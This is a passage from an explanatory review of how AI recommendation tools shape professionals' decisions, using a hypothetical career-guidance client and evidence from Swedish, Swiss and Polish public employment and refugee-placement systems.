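The X-ray results suggest that the screen should sometimes show no prediction, because the uncertain predictions were the harmful ones. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* reaches a similar conclusion in theory. When a person and a tool rely on some of the same information, the person counts it twice, so she does better without the tool's output unless the tool is capable enough to make up for that error.

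People also put in less effort when the screen shows high confidence. Fact-checkers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI gave it a 100% chance of being true than when it gave it a 50% chance. That is sensible if the AI's confidence is reliable. But in the recruitment experiment, 181 professional recruiters judged the mathematical ability of 44 applicants, and those with the better AI read less carefully and missed some brilliant applicants (Collins, 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*).

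Marta's screen would be misleading if it called the first suggestion a "strong match". An accurate wording, at least for clients like those in the Flemish data, would be "About one time in six, the first suggestion is the job people take next". A deployer can still hide that sentence or replace it with a green tick.

### Explanations and feedback

An explanation shows why the tool made a suggestion, so that the professional can catch bad reasoning. Explanations had no detectable average effect in the 2024 meta-analysis, and they can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on defences against manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task from scratch.

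By that standard, "suggested because of five years as an order picker" is a poor explanation. The counsellor can confirm it at a glance, but it doesn't help her judge whether Marta should do the job. "Involves lifting 20 kilos; shifts start at 5.30" is better, because she can check both in a few seconds against what Marta tells her. Reading the explanation takes time in every appointment, and a deployer can collapse the panel or leave it out.

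Professionals may also need to find out when the tool was wrong, because people learn little when feedback is late, noisy or missing. Berger and colleagues, who first made this argument in late 2025, cite an earlier survey in which only 6 of 124 studies of people deciding with AI told participants the correct answers. In three experiments with data on individual cases, they found that people learned over time to follow a better AI, but only where the task gave them informative signals about when to do so.

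Feedback alone may not be enough. In the fact-checking experiment, participants saw the correct answer after every statement and still gave too little weight to the AI. Their main problem was overconfidence in their own judgment. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 for correcting their distrust of the AI. Thirty or forty statements may be too few to learn from, and the feedback came without explanations. The radiologists, by contrast, had reasonable confidence in themselves but too little in the AI. It would therefore make sense to show radiologists the tool's record and to show overconfident counsellors their own. Compiling either record is expensive in career guidance because someone has to contact clients months later, and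 a deployer can end this follow-up by cutting its budget.

### The professional's view first

The tool can first show the professional the case and an empty field for her own view, then display its suggestions once she has filled it in. This keeps the suggestions from influencing her initial judgment and records what she would have decided alone. Some of the intensive-care physicians wanted to work in this order anyway, saying that flags about unusual features would be useful to them only after they had formed their own impression.

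*AI Watchdog* cites evidence that measures of this kind reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. The design can fail when the tool is good but the professional is stubborn. The radiologists in the knee study answered first and then rarely changed their answers to match the tool's, but the study had no comparison group that saw the tool's answer first, so it can't show how much the order mattered.

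The professional has to make a full unaided judgement in every case, so the tool saves no time on that part of the work. The radiologists in the X-ray study took 2.8 minutes per patient. A counsellor could write down two occupations in one minute, but the deployer can make the field optional, and a counsellor with a full waiting room can type "warehouse" without making a full judgement.

### Steps that force reflection

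Committing to a view first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which users who had to consider why the AI's suggestion might be wrong relied on bad suggestions significantly less than people who saw ordinary explanations. Stricter versions improved decisions more, but users found them less usable, and too much interruption can overload people and make their work worse.

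*AI Watchdog* reports that three of these steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations in a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They did worst with participants who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, presumably the people the designers most wanted to reach.

The question "Why might this suggestion be wrong?" will probably also become less useful with repetition, because by the fortieth client a counsellor will have a stock answer. Gérard Cachon, a professor of operations at Wharton, argues in Wharton Human AI Research's discussion that careful inspection gets more expensive to motivate as AI improves, because workers learn that they will seldom find anything. If a tool is wrong once in 50 cases, a counsellor has to check 50 suggestions on average to find one error. A developer could ask the question only in cases with a specific warning sign, such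 as a physically heavy job for someone with a long work history. However, a deployer can generally turn the step off, and complaints from staff would give it a reason to do so.

### A reason for every override

When a professional departs from the recommendation, some systems ask her why, using a text box or a menu. The developer can learn from these reasons what the tool lacks, as "client can't lift" would show in Marta's case. Sweden's employment service has recorded reasons of this kind.

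But having to type an explanation for each override makes disagreeing slower than agreeing. If an override takes 40 seconds of typing and acceptance takes one click, a busy counsellor has a reason to accept, and a measure meant to document her judgement discourages her from using it. None of the experiments described here tested this requirement by itself, so the size of the effect is unclear. An obvious remedy is to ask for one sentence whichever option she chooses, which takes more time overall but doesn't favour the tool. A deployer that wants counsellors to follow the tool more often can still require the explanation only for overrides, and the screen will still appear to support accountability.

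### Correcting the inputs and running the tool again

When a suggestion is wrong because the tool lacks a fact, the professional should be able to add the fact and get a new list of suggestions. This uses her knowledge to improve the output, whereas overriding only rejects it. It also shows her what the tool responds to.

There is little direct evidence. *AI Watchdog* mentions a study in which people were better at checking and steering an AI's data analysis when they could edit its steps and assumptions. In two of the screens that Sivaraman and colleagues built, physicians selected a treatment and saw the predicted risk for similar patients who had received it. This let them test a plan but not correct a fact, and some used it to choose between options they already had in mind. It failed when too few similar patients had received the treatment. One physician thought the screen had the most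 potential of all, but said it "never really provided an answer".

A career tool would have the same trouble with unusual clients, who need it most. The developer also has to build fields for the missing facts. The Ghent model takes jobs, dates and education, so it has no field for a bad back. A rerun can also confuse people, as Fischer found when his list suddenly grew. Showing which entry removed or added each occupation would help. Typing in the facts might take two or three minutes. A deployer that wants identical CVs treated identically can lock the fields.

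### Two screens for Marta

Two versions of the software could present the same ranking differently. The first opens with "Recommended: warehouse worker", a green badge and a button marked "Add to plan". The other four occupations are behind a link. If the counsellor chooses one of them, a box appears for her to enter a reason. She can accept the recommendation in ten seconds, and formally she has made the decision.

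The second opens with Marta's work history and has the counsellor enter the occupations she has in mind. She writes "warehouse, maybe office work". Five occupations then appear in alphabetical order, with working conditions beside each and a note that the list is based only on the CV and leaves out health, transport, childcare and unpaid work. The counsellor asks Marta about all four. She enters the lifting restriction, the bus times, the weekends and the six years Marta spent doing invoices and wages at the garage, then runs the tool again. Warehouse worker drops off the list, and accounts assistant may now appear. The counsellor adds one sentence about the choice she and Marta have made.

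Nobody has compared these two screens in a test. The second looks better for Marta, but part of the benefit comes from the four questions, which a printed card could also prompt. The second screen might take six minutes of a twenty-minute appointment, which would add up to over an hour a day for a counsellor with twelve clients. *Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) treats the interaction between person and AI as one of six elements of design; others include the organisation around the decision and how success is measured. The review grew out of workshops and offers no new experiments, but it warns that tools that require a complete redesign of the work struggle to be accepted, while less advanced tools that fit existing routines may succeed.

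That favours the first screen, and a deployer could make the second work much like it by changing ordinary settings. The deployer could make the opening question optional, sort the list by rank, hide the note about missing information and ask for reasons only when the counsellor disagrees. The developer can make this harder by leaving out those settings and never displaying a single best match, but the counsellor would still need the six minutes.

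## What consulting professionals during development achieves

A working counsellor could have told the developer that six minutes is a long time for one screen in a twenty-minute appointment, and that clients like Marta turn down jobs because of bus times. Developers consult professionals to learn such things before release. The evidence that consultation also keeps the finished tool in a supporting role is much weaker.

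### How much power professionals get

Consultation can mean anything from a questionnaire to a veto. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) distinguishes between consulting people (asking them to rank policies, for instance), including them (having them discuss options that someone else has defined) and collaborating with them (having them create candidate designs). For a tool like Marta's, the usual forms might work like this:

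| Form | What counsellors might do | What the developer or employment service can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews and surveys | Explain that bus times often rule out a job | Leave bus times out |
| Joint design | Sketch a screen with working conditions beside each job | Choose which sketches to build |
| Pilot | Use the tool for a month and report its mistakes | Release it with the mistakes |
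| Advisory board | Meet every quarter and recommend a delay | Go ahead anyway |
| A say over launch | Refuse to approve the release | Change the tool after they approve it |

A survey gives professionals the least power, even when many of them answer it. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) points out that researchers can add up people's preferences fairly and still decide for themselves what those preferences mean for the design. A pilot produces better information because people react to a real tool, but by then changes are expensive and the employment service may already have signed a contract.

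Few projects reach the lower rows of the table. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) cites a survey of more than 80 papers in which most projects used people as sources of information without giving them any control. One of the paper's own cases, from Oakland, California, comes closer to giving people a say over launch. The city council may approve new surveillance technology only after considering the recommendation of a Privacy Advisory Commission and deciding that the benefits outweigh the costs. But the council still makes the decision, and the commission consisted of nine volunteers with no full-time staff. A lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents the commission had requested.

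Professionals can also take jobs where they make the decisions. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) argues that social workers should hold these roles in product teams, governance and policy. It cites an earlier review of child welfare algorithms, whose developers had focused on modelling risk and largely left out what caseworkers knew.

### What careers professionals ask for

The largest recent study of careers professionals is the Canadian Career Development Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence in Career and Workforce Development* (2026). The foundation surveyed 370 practitioners in late 2025 and held three focus groups with 38 people in early 2026. It recruited through professional networks, and 25 of the 38 took part in a workshop before a careers conference, so the sample probably leans towards people active in the profession. Only 13% of survey respondents worked in publicly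 funded employment services, where Marta has her appointment.

Of the respondents, 84% already used AI with clients at least sometimes, although 82% had no formal training in AI and ethics and 47% were uncomfortable using AI. Only four fully trusted AI to judge a client's needs. Most (78%) considered it extremely or quite important that career development experts develop and evaluate a tool before anyone recommends it.

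In the focus groups, practitioners mostly wanted help with paperwork and information, such as case notes, follow-up reminders and employment trends in small local labour markets, where public data is limited. They wanted to design tools with developers from the start, not just test them at the end. They also wanted a say when services buy tools. One group proposed a voluntary certificate for developers who understood career development and followed a code of ethics.

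Participants feared that AI would eliminate jobs and make the service worse. They thought that funders were already accepting "diluted" AI services as good enough, and they asked governments not to use AI to cut salary costs. They also worried that clients who let AI write their applications would never learn to describe their own skills. One group described common AI intake tools as "notoriously wrong" and harmful, though this claim rests on the participants' word.

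The focus groups give no clear answer on whether a tool like Marta's should exist. One group wanted AI to stay out of career decisions altogether, because these involve values, culture and trauma. Another liked the idea of AI suggesting occupations the client had never considered. A developer who consulted only the first group would probably build a note-taking tool, but the same developer might build a recommender after consulting only the second.

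Careers professionals at British universities expressed similar hopes and fears. Robertson (2026) interviewed eleven of them, from early adopters to sceptics, for *Integrating AI and Human Careers Guidance in Higher Education*, a study funded by Jisc, the digital agency for UK universities and colleges. They found AI good at drafting CVs and interview questions and hoped it would free time for complex cases. But they thought that empathy, trust and an understanding of the student's situation had to come from a person. They worried about data protection and about students losing the ability to analyse their own skills. One complained that "everybody's CV ends up reading the same". Another thought that a service that refused to use AI would be on "a much quicker road to irrelevance and extinction", which is a reason to adopt a tool whether or not it helps students.

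The University of Aberdeen's toolkit, which leaves meaning and judgement to the adviser, came out of these eleven interviews. In both studies, people talked mainly about AI in general, often chatbots such as ChatGPT, so a developer can learn from them what the profession wants, but not whether a particular screen works. CareerChatUK, which makes a careers chatbot and so has an interest in the findings, helped design the Canadian study's survey, analysed the results and co-wrote the report.

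### What consultation changed in two tools

The training tool CARE shows what consultation can change in a product. Hsu, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Helping the Helper*, built it for volunteers who counsel people by chat on the online service 7 Cups. CARE uses language models from before ChatGPT, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It reads the last five messages of a practice chat, predicts which counselling strategies would fit, such as an open question or an expression of support, and suggests up to three replies. The volunteer can send a reply unchanged, edit it or ignore it.

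Counsellors influenced the design early on. New volunteers often had to wait for an experienced colleague to comment on a difficult chat, which was one reason for building the tool. After feedback from 7 Cups counsellors, the developers added a typing indicator and an option to hide the suggestions.

Fifteen volunteers in the United States then tried CARE in simulated chats, with researchers playing the person in need of support. Thirteen kept the suggestions open throughout, though four participants said in interviews that being able to hide them was important. While suggestions were visible, the volunteers clicked on one before 75 of their 199 replies, and in 45 of those 75 they sent the suggestion unchanged. Twelve of the fifteen liked being reminded of counselling strategies, a feature the developers had planned from the start. Eight said the tool disrupted their thinking.

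Consultation thus gave the volunteers a control that most of them didn't use. The control may still be valuable to the few who want it, and one session of about an hour is too short to show how people use a tool once they know it well. But the test did not show that the control protects a counsellor's judgement, and it did not measure whether the replies were better or whether anyone learned anything.

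Consulting users can also widen a tool's use. Hsu and colleagues designed CARE for training, so that no real person in distress would be at the other end. Some volunteers imagined using it in live chats, and one liked the idea of switching it on for unfamiliar subjects. Hsu and colleagues also see potential for live use, with appropriate safeguards, and have published the code.

Tan, Soh and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Social Service with AI*, went further by having professionals test a tool on real cases. They worked with two government-funded social service agencies in a Southeast Asian country. Twenty-seven practitioners attended 90-minute workshops in late 2023, where they complained about rewriting the same case notes for different readers and piecing together an assessment from many pages. The researchers then built a GPT-4 prototype with a menu of outputs that matched these complaints.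 It could rewrite rough notes in the agencies' report formats, assess a client's risks and strengths, and draft a plan based on one of three common approaches, including cognitive behavioural therapy.

In May 2024, another 24 practitioners from one of the agencies tried the tool on anonymised files from recent clients. The reports it wrote were often good enough to copy and paste, but its assessments had more serious gaps. In a case of family conflict, it left out the main danger, and a social worker asked, "Where is the violence?" It recommended a family workshop for a client who was reluctant to accept outside help, and cognitive behavioural therapy for one who, in the social worker's judgement, lacked the intellectual capacity for it. It also lacked information about which parenting workshops existed locally and how they worked.

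The developers learned about these gaps because people who knew the clients checked the output. A test on invented cases might have missed some of them. A current model would probably miss less, and a better form could ask about local services. Tan and colleagues did not test a corrected version, so the study shows that practitioners can find such faults but does not show whether a developer will fix them.

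Not all the practitioners wanted the tool to stay in a supporting role. Two social workers saw it as a possible substitute for a supervisor. One thought it could help move a case forward "without having to consult with their supervisor", and the other called it a "readily-available supervisor". Supervisors, however, worried that junior staff would rely on it too much.

### The Polish profiling system

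The developers of CARE and the social work prototype had little reason to resist professionals' feedback, since adding a hide button takes almost no effort. Poland's ministry of labour, by contrast, consulted professionals on a system that would ration help.

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, or profiles, that determined what help they could get. A caseworker answered 16 questions during an interview with the client, the software took another eight answers from its records, and a formula turned the answers into points. People in the third profile did not have to look for work, but they lost the right to regular job programmes. Caseworkers formally made the final decision but rarely changed the software's result.

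On paper, the ministry involved professionals thoroughly. Managers and front-line staff from eight employment offices were on the team that wrote the questions and agreed how many points each answer should earn. Twenty-four offices tried out a draft in 2013 and commented on the wording.

But the ministry decided how many people would get help. It wanted about 60% of the unemployed in the second profile, which gave access to the widest range of programmes, and 20% in each of the others. A statistician adjusted the formula to come close to those shares. Nobody had analysed what the people in each group needed or estimated their chances of finding work. In 2015, after the law had passed, the ministry quietly raised the target for the second profile to 70% and lowered the others to 15% each. By the ministry's own estimate, this change affected hundreds of thousands of people.

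This was largely because of money. Before the reform, about 90% of the unemployed belonged to groups with priority for job programmes, far more than the budget could cover. The formula let the ministry shrink the priority group without having to defend the cut in public. The ministry kept the scoring secret until the Panoptykon Foundation, a watchdog group, obtained it through the courts.

The professionals on the team had some influence on the design. They believed that many people registered as unemployed only to get free health insurance, and they saw the third profile as a way to cope with staff shortages. The questionnaire therefore included a question about why the client had registered, and an interest in health insurance counted as a sign of lower employability. Another question was about what clients would do to improve their chances. Willingness to work without a contract counted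 in their favour, although Polish law requires a written contract.

The team consisted of ministry and employment office staff and included none of the people it was sorting. Pandey and Saxena describe a similar gap in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores families for the risk of child maltreatment. The county called community engagement a priority and listed six project meetings. The outside participants it named were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. None of the documents Pandey and Saxena examined lists affected families as participants.

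They argue that public agencies record the kinds of input that fit their forms and lose the rest, especially the objection that the system shouldn't exist. At Marta's employment service, "add a field for bus times" would fit on a feedback form, but "don't buy this" might not. Their evidence, 22 documents from three hand-picked cases, is thin for such a broad theory. They also interpret even Oakland's partial success as the same problem moved elsewhere, which makes the theory hard to refute. Still, it suggests a useful check on any consultation, which is to ask whether it could have ended in a decision not to use the system.

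### Does consultation keep the tool in a supporting role?

Professionals who take part in development can point out missing facts and catch errors, and they learn where the tool fails before they depend on it. A social worker who has seen it miss violence will presumably check for violence herself. Taking part therefore makes professionals more likely to use the tool well, but it doesn't constrain how anyone else uses it.

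Suppose twenty counsellors help design the careful version of Marta's screen, which asks for the counsellor's own ideas first. Two years later, a new manager makes that question optional. This breaks no promise, because the counsellors gave advice without being promised anything in return. A counsellor who joined last month doesn't know why the question was there. When the contract ends, the service can buy a different product whose developer never met any of them.

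The people consulted may also differ from the people who will use the tool. Hsu and colleagues mainly wanted to help beginners, but they recruited volunteers who had completed at least 25 chats and had good ratings. Experienced volunteers were a sensible choice for judging the suggestions because they know what a good reply looks like, but they are less useful for finding out whether a nervous beginner would send a bad one.

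Professionals also have interests that can affect their advice. A counsellor whose job is at risk has a reason to insist that software can't do her work, and an overworked one has a reason to welcome a tool that sends clients away, as the Polish staff did. Either could still be right. If a counsellor reports that the tool ignored a client's back injury, the developer can check the case. If she says that only a person can help someone choose a career, the developer would need a trial to test the claim, because asking more counsellors wouldn't settle it.

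None of these studies compared tools built with and without professionals' input, or followed a tool for years to see who was still making the decisions. The claim that consultation keeps a tool in a supporting role is therefore untested, and the Polish case is evidence against any strong version of it.

### Influence that outlasts the project

Professionals can argue that they need more than an advisory role, and that their role should be written into terms that bind the deployer. This idea has a precedent in participatory design, the tradition behind today's workshops, which began as a political project to give workers power over the technology they used. Pandey and Saxena point out that one of its founding projects, UTOPIA, produced a legal agreement backed by trade unions. Later designers continued to hold workshops, but mostly without the unions.

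Procurement is one opportunity, because a buyer can set conditions that a volunteer in a workshop can't. An employment service could require that no client receive a list without an appointment, that the vendor keep the counsellor's opening question, and that staff representatives approve any change to either. These terms would last as long as the contract if somebody enforced them and the service didn't agree to drop them.

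Professional standards reach further in one respect, because they still apply when a counsellor changes jobs. In the Canadian survey, 86% of respondents thought clear guidelines on AI were extremely or quite important. A code of conduct could forbid a counsellor to pass on a recommendation she hadn't checked, but it could not stop her employer from putting the same recommender on a tablet in the waiting room. The proposed certificate for developers would be voluntary, so it would constrain developers only if services refused to buy from those without one.

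Collective agreements bind the employer directly. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT, 2026) lists a 2026 agreement at Eastern Illinois University under which generative AI "will be used to support Employees' expertise, not replace it". Developers say almost the same thing in their papers, but here the employer has promised it to a union that can hold it to account. The agreement also rules out layoffs from union-represented positions "as a direct result" of using these tools.

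The word "direct" still leaves the employer many ways to cut posts. A university could leave posts empty when people retire, or blame a layoff on falling enrolment. The quoted clauses also don't help a counsellor who keeps her job but has time only to read out the top of the list. A stronger agreement for Marta's service would also set the length of appointments and the number of clients per counsellor.

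Health workers have won similar terms. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh secured AI protections in their latest contract, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026). The American health provider Kaiser Permanente has an agreement with the Alliance of Health Care Unions that brings workers' views into decisions about AI, according to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*.

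Romeo (2026) reports in *Mental Health Workers Say Algorithmic Triage Is Hurting Patients* that mental health workers are still seeking safeguards through both bargaining and legislation. Public-sector unions in Ontario have also brought AI clauses into contract talks, but an arbitration ruling there showed that employers resist them, according to the Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026).

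A union also represents its members rather than their clients. If a trial found that people like Marta did better with the recommender alone, a clause against replacement would protect the counsellor's job but leave Marta worse off. The Canadian practitioners want governments to demand evidence of outcomes before they endorse AI tools for career services. This would help clients more if governments also demanded evidence of the outcomes counsellors achieve.

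## What caseworkers do with recommendations in public services

There is little evidence about the outcomes professionals achieve when they follow or override a tool, but public agencies have produced some. They make the same kind of decision thousands of times and keep records, and a few have let researchers compare officials' decisions with the software's recommendations. The records also give an adherence rate, the share of cases in which the official followed the recommendation. The experience of Sweden, Switzerland and Poland makes it hard to treat this rate as a measure of who is deciding, with the software in charge at 99% and the officials in charge at 60%.

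### Sweden's employment service

At the Swedish public employment service, software recommends whether an unemployed person should look for work alone or get a place on a programme, and a caseworker decides. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) analyses 130,705 such decisions by 892 caseworkers about people who became unemployed in 2022.

The software predicts whether a person will find work within six months without help. It uses 26 pieces of information, including age, country of birth, disability, occupation and earlier unemployment, as well as facts about the person's postcode area. It produces a score between 0 and 1, but the caseworker sees only a category, so she can't tell how close her client came to being placed in a different one. The categories are independent search, job search assistance (coaching, CV writing and interview practice from a private provider) and intensive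 support (such as vocational training or a language course).

The tool was mediocre, classifying 68% of outcomes correctly by the service's own figures, compared with 57% for random classification. Its training records were also incomplete. When staff checked case files by hand, they found that 20–25% included a job or full-time course missing from the register. Caseworkers therefore had room to improve on the tool's classifications when they met with the client.

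Clients book a time slot for a remote meeting without knowing whom they will meet, and the service spreads the slots among caseworkers unsystematically. Rambjer confirmed that clients' characteristics had almost nothing to do with which caseworker they got. So if one caseworker's clients find more work than another's, the caseworkers' decisions are the likely cause. Caseworkers do little for clients besides making these decisions, since private firms do the coaching and a separate unit monitors the job search.

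### Did help go to the people who needed it?

Rambjer's main measure is the share of people left to search alone who found full-time work within six months. It reflects how well caseworkers decide who should get a programme. A caseworker who is good at spotting people who will cope alone saves the programme places for others, so the people she leaves to search alone do well.

A fair comparison between caseworkers and software has to hold constant the share of clients left to search for work alone, because anyone can get a high job-finding rate by choosing only the strongest clients. In the Swedish averages, caseworkers left 87.4% of clients to search alone, and 56.5% of those found work. The software would have left 91% alone, with 56.6% finding work. The rates are almost equal, but the caseworkers left a smaller share of clients to search alone, so their rate should have been higher.

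The software's rate is hard to estimate. If the software would have left Marta alone but her caseworker put her on a course, nobody knows whether she would have found a job by herself. Rambjer gets around this by comparing caseworkers who left different shares of their clients alone. At any given cutoff, the software would leave alone everyone who scores above it. Some caseworkers left perhaps 85% of this group alone and others 95%. Since clients reached caseworkers more or less at random, Rambjer can plot each caseworker's employment rate against the share she left alone, then extend the line to 100%. The value there estimates what share of the group would have found work if everyone in it had searched alone. Repeating this at many cutoffs gives the software's results for any number of programme places.

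| Who chooses the people who search alone | Share finding full-time work, compared with choosing at random |
| --- | --- |
| Caseworkers | +0.5 points |
| Software, with the service's cutoffs | +1.8 points |
| Software, ranking by score alone | +2.8 points |

The caseworkers' discretion lowered the measure by 1.3 points, and only 20% of them did better than the software as the service used it. About 71% did better than chance. Rambjer's text at one point calls the 0.5 difference from chance a loss, but the results table and the arithmetic both show a gain. The 1.3-point drop means that caseworkers gave more of the programme places to people who would have managed without one, not that jobs were lost.

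The last row of the table shows another loss of about one point, nearly as large as the loss from caseworkers' discretion. It arose because the service made programmes easier to get the longer someone had been out of work, which took places away from people who had just lost their jobs but were at high risk of staying unemployed. The service may have had good reasons to favour people who had already waited a long time, but its policy also weakened the ranking somewhat, so the caseworkers were not solely responsible for the total loss.

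### Need and benefit

Giving a place to someone who would have managed anyway can be the right decision if she gains more from it than others would. Suppose Marta has a 45% chance of finding work alone and a 60% chance after a bookkeeping course. Another client, Jonas, has a 20% chance alone and 22% after the course. Jonas needs help more, and Marta benefits more. Rambjer writes the value of giving someone a place as:

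α(1 − y₀) + (1 − α)(y₁ − y₀)

Here y₀ is the chance of finding work without the programme, y₁ is the chance with it, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight that policymakers put on need compared with benefit. If α is 0.5, a place is worth 0.41 for Jonas and 0.35 for Marta, so Jonas should get it. If α is 0.2, the values are about 0.18 for Jonas and 0.23 for Marta, so Marta should get it.

The software estimates only y₀, a client's chance of finding work without a programme. Ranking clients by y₀ is sure to be best only if those with a better chance of finding work alone always benefit less from a programme. Rambjer thinks this is unlikely to hold for every client. Even if a tool predicted unemployment perfectly, a caseworker could therefore still help by judging who would benefit from a programme.

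The Swedish caseworkers don't seem to have been good at giving places to the people who would gain most, because those who overrode the software more often had fewer clients in work. The average caseworker's clients were 1.4 percentage points less likely to be in full-time work after six months than those of a caseworker who never overrides, and they earned about 3% less. Some early loss is normal because people on a programme have less time to apply for jobs, but most of this loss came from whom the caseworkers chose rather than how many places they gave out. After a year the effect on employment was smaller and could have been due to chance. Rambjer had twelve-month results for fewer than half the cases and nothing reliable beyond that, so a training course whose benefits appear in the third year would count as a failure here.

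### Why the caseworkers disagreed

Caseworkers had to give a reason whenever they rejected a recommendation of job search assistance, and these reasons affect how to interpret the 1.3 points. The most common reason was that the client already had some work or was about to start a job. Others were that the client sat on a company's board or was already getting help from an organisation that employers and unions run for people who lose their jobs. The service's guidelines list all of these as grounds for refusing a programme, so the caseworkers were largely applying rules that the software didn't include. A few extra questions on the registration form would probably have made many of these overrides unnecessary.

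Some clients also made caseworkers' results look unfairly poor. Those on company boards were about 17 percentage points less likely than average to find full-time work within six months. A caseworker who correctly refused them a programme left them to search alone, which lowered her score.

Some caseworkers gave way because the client didn't want the programme. These clients did worst, with an employment rate 32 points below average. The service allows caseworkers to insist, and a client who still refuses can lose benefits. Whether giving way was a mistake depends on what a caseworker's job is. It was a mistake by the study's measure, but many career counsellors would say that a client's refusal should count for a lot.

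When caseworkers wrote that a client was likely to find work without help, they were right more often than chance. About 62% of these clients found full-time work, compared with a benchmark of 56%. Caseworkers may have forecast less well elsewhere, because these were follow-up meetings, which tend to be longer, and having to write a reason may have made them more careful. Still, poor judgment of clients probably doesn't explain the whole loss.

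The caseworkers who beat the software were no more experienced than the others, earned the same, and overrode it less often. More of their clients found work overall, but this is partly a result of how Rambjer selected these caseworkers, which was by the employment rate of the clients they didn't send to programmes. The clients they did send did no better after a year than other caseworkers' clients, and possibly worse. Their strength seems to have been recognising who needed no help.

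### Immigrants and natives

The software recommended a programme for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of people born in Sweden. Immigrants found work less often, but Rambjer estimates that a gap of about 7 percentage points remained after allowing for this. The caseworkers nearly closed the gap, mostly by adding places for natives. They gave programmes to 15.3% of immigrants and 12.7% of natives.

Rambjer describes the software as biased against natives and says the caseworkers corrected this. That description is reasonable if a programme place is a benefit that the state should share out fairly. But natives whose caseworkers overrode the software more often were less likely to be in work after six months, while immigrants' employment didn't change detectably. The natives gained fairer access to programmes that, at least in the short run, didn't help them. Whether a service counts this as a success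 for human discretion therefore depends on whether it checks for equal access or employment.

By Rambjer's measure, which again allows for differences in job prospects, caseworkers also introduced a bias against women. The software recommended programmes for 9.7% of women and 8.4% of men, but caseworkers gave them to 12.3% of women and 14.3% of men. Caseworkers also widened the software's existing bias against younger clients.

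The study is the best available evidence on discretion in an employment service, but it covers only one part of the work. It leaves out people under 25, many of the long-term unemployed, and anyone who needed an interpreter or couldn't register online. The caseworkers sorted clients in a remote meeting. The study didn't measure the kind of work done by Marta's counsellor, who discovers the garage invoices and talks through what office work would involve. Sweden also replaced the software in April 2023 with a version that is right about 75% of the time and shows caseworkers which facts mattered most. This might help them see when the software is missing something.

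### Swiss officers and the random canton

Unlike the Swedish caseworkers, who could talk to the client, Swiss placement officers normally don't talk to the refugees they assign to one of the country's 26 cantons. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues tested a tool called GeoMatch with the Swiss State Secretariat for Migration between January 2020 and June 2023. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) reports results for 2,000 refugee cases, each a single person or a family.

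GeoMatch predicts how much of the next three years a refugee would spend in work in each canton, using a few facts such as age, sex, nationality and native language. It then recommends a canton that raises expected employment across all refugees while staying within the quotas for each canton and for several nationalities. Cases arrive one at a time, so the tool also has to keep places free for later refugees who may need them more.

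Half the cases got GeoMatch's recommendation. The other half got a canton that the computer drew at random under separate but identical quotas, which is close to how Switzerland normally places such refugees. The screen looked the same either way, and officers didn't know which kind of recommendation they were seeing. Because both halves filled the same share of places in each canton, GeoMatch could do better only by matching people to places better, not by sending more people to Zurich.

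GeoMatch raised employment among refugees slightly. Those in the half placed at random worked in 22.3% of the months in their first three years, and GeoMatch raised this by 2.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 4.33, so the true gain could be close to zero. The gain was 3.9 points for people placed in 2022 and 2023, after most of the pandemic's disruption, but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison. The effect grew over time. After three years, at least one adult had a job in 47.7% of the randomly placed cases, and GeoMatch added about 5 points. Some of the researchers built GeoMatch themselves, but the random assignment and official employment records leave little room for bias. This is a good result for a tool that costs little to run and ignores education and work experience.

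Officers had the final say, and they followed 96.5% of GeoMatch's recommendations and 97.3% of the random ones. The difference could be due to chance, which suggests that the officers weren't paying attention to whether a recommendation was good.

Even a very careful officer would have had little reason to prefer one canton to another for these refugees. Officials place them from records that don't include education, occupation, work history or knowledge of the local language, and refugees' own preferences count only in narrow legal exceptions. The trial also left out people whom the law tied to a particular canton, which removed many of the cases where an officer would have had an obvious objection. The random recommendations imitated the usual procedure, so they would have looked normal.

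The overrides also suggest that officers were reading the files. They overrode about 3% of recommendations, and their written explanations show that many of these cases involved family ties, family-reunification rules or medical needs, which matter a great deal to refugees and which the tool didn't use.

The officers could not tell when GeoMatch's forecasts were poor, because the outcome being forecast took three years to appear. The first models were trained on labour-market data from before the pandemic, and they had no detectable effect on employment for people placed in 2020 and 2021. Yet the published averages suggest that officers followed about 98% of GeoMatch's recommendations in those two years, compared with 96% in the next two. A service can't rely on such officers to catch a failing model, so somebody has to check the forecasts against what happens to people.

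Bansak and colleagues conclude that predictive tools can improve public decisions "when used to support, rather than replace, human decision-makers". The trial supports the claim that the tool helped, but it did not compare support with replacement, because no group of refugees was placed by the software alone. Officers followed about 97% of recommendations, so employment in such a group would probably have been much the same. The case for the officers rests on the other 3%, where they can do good that months in work do not measure, such as sending a patient to the canton that can treat her.

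### Poland's half a per cent

In Poland, software sorted unemployed people into three profiles. Caseworkers there overrode the software even less often, although they met clients face to face. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, cites a ministry figure that caseworkers changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article about the system's abolition, gives a rate of just under one in a hundred.

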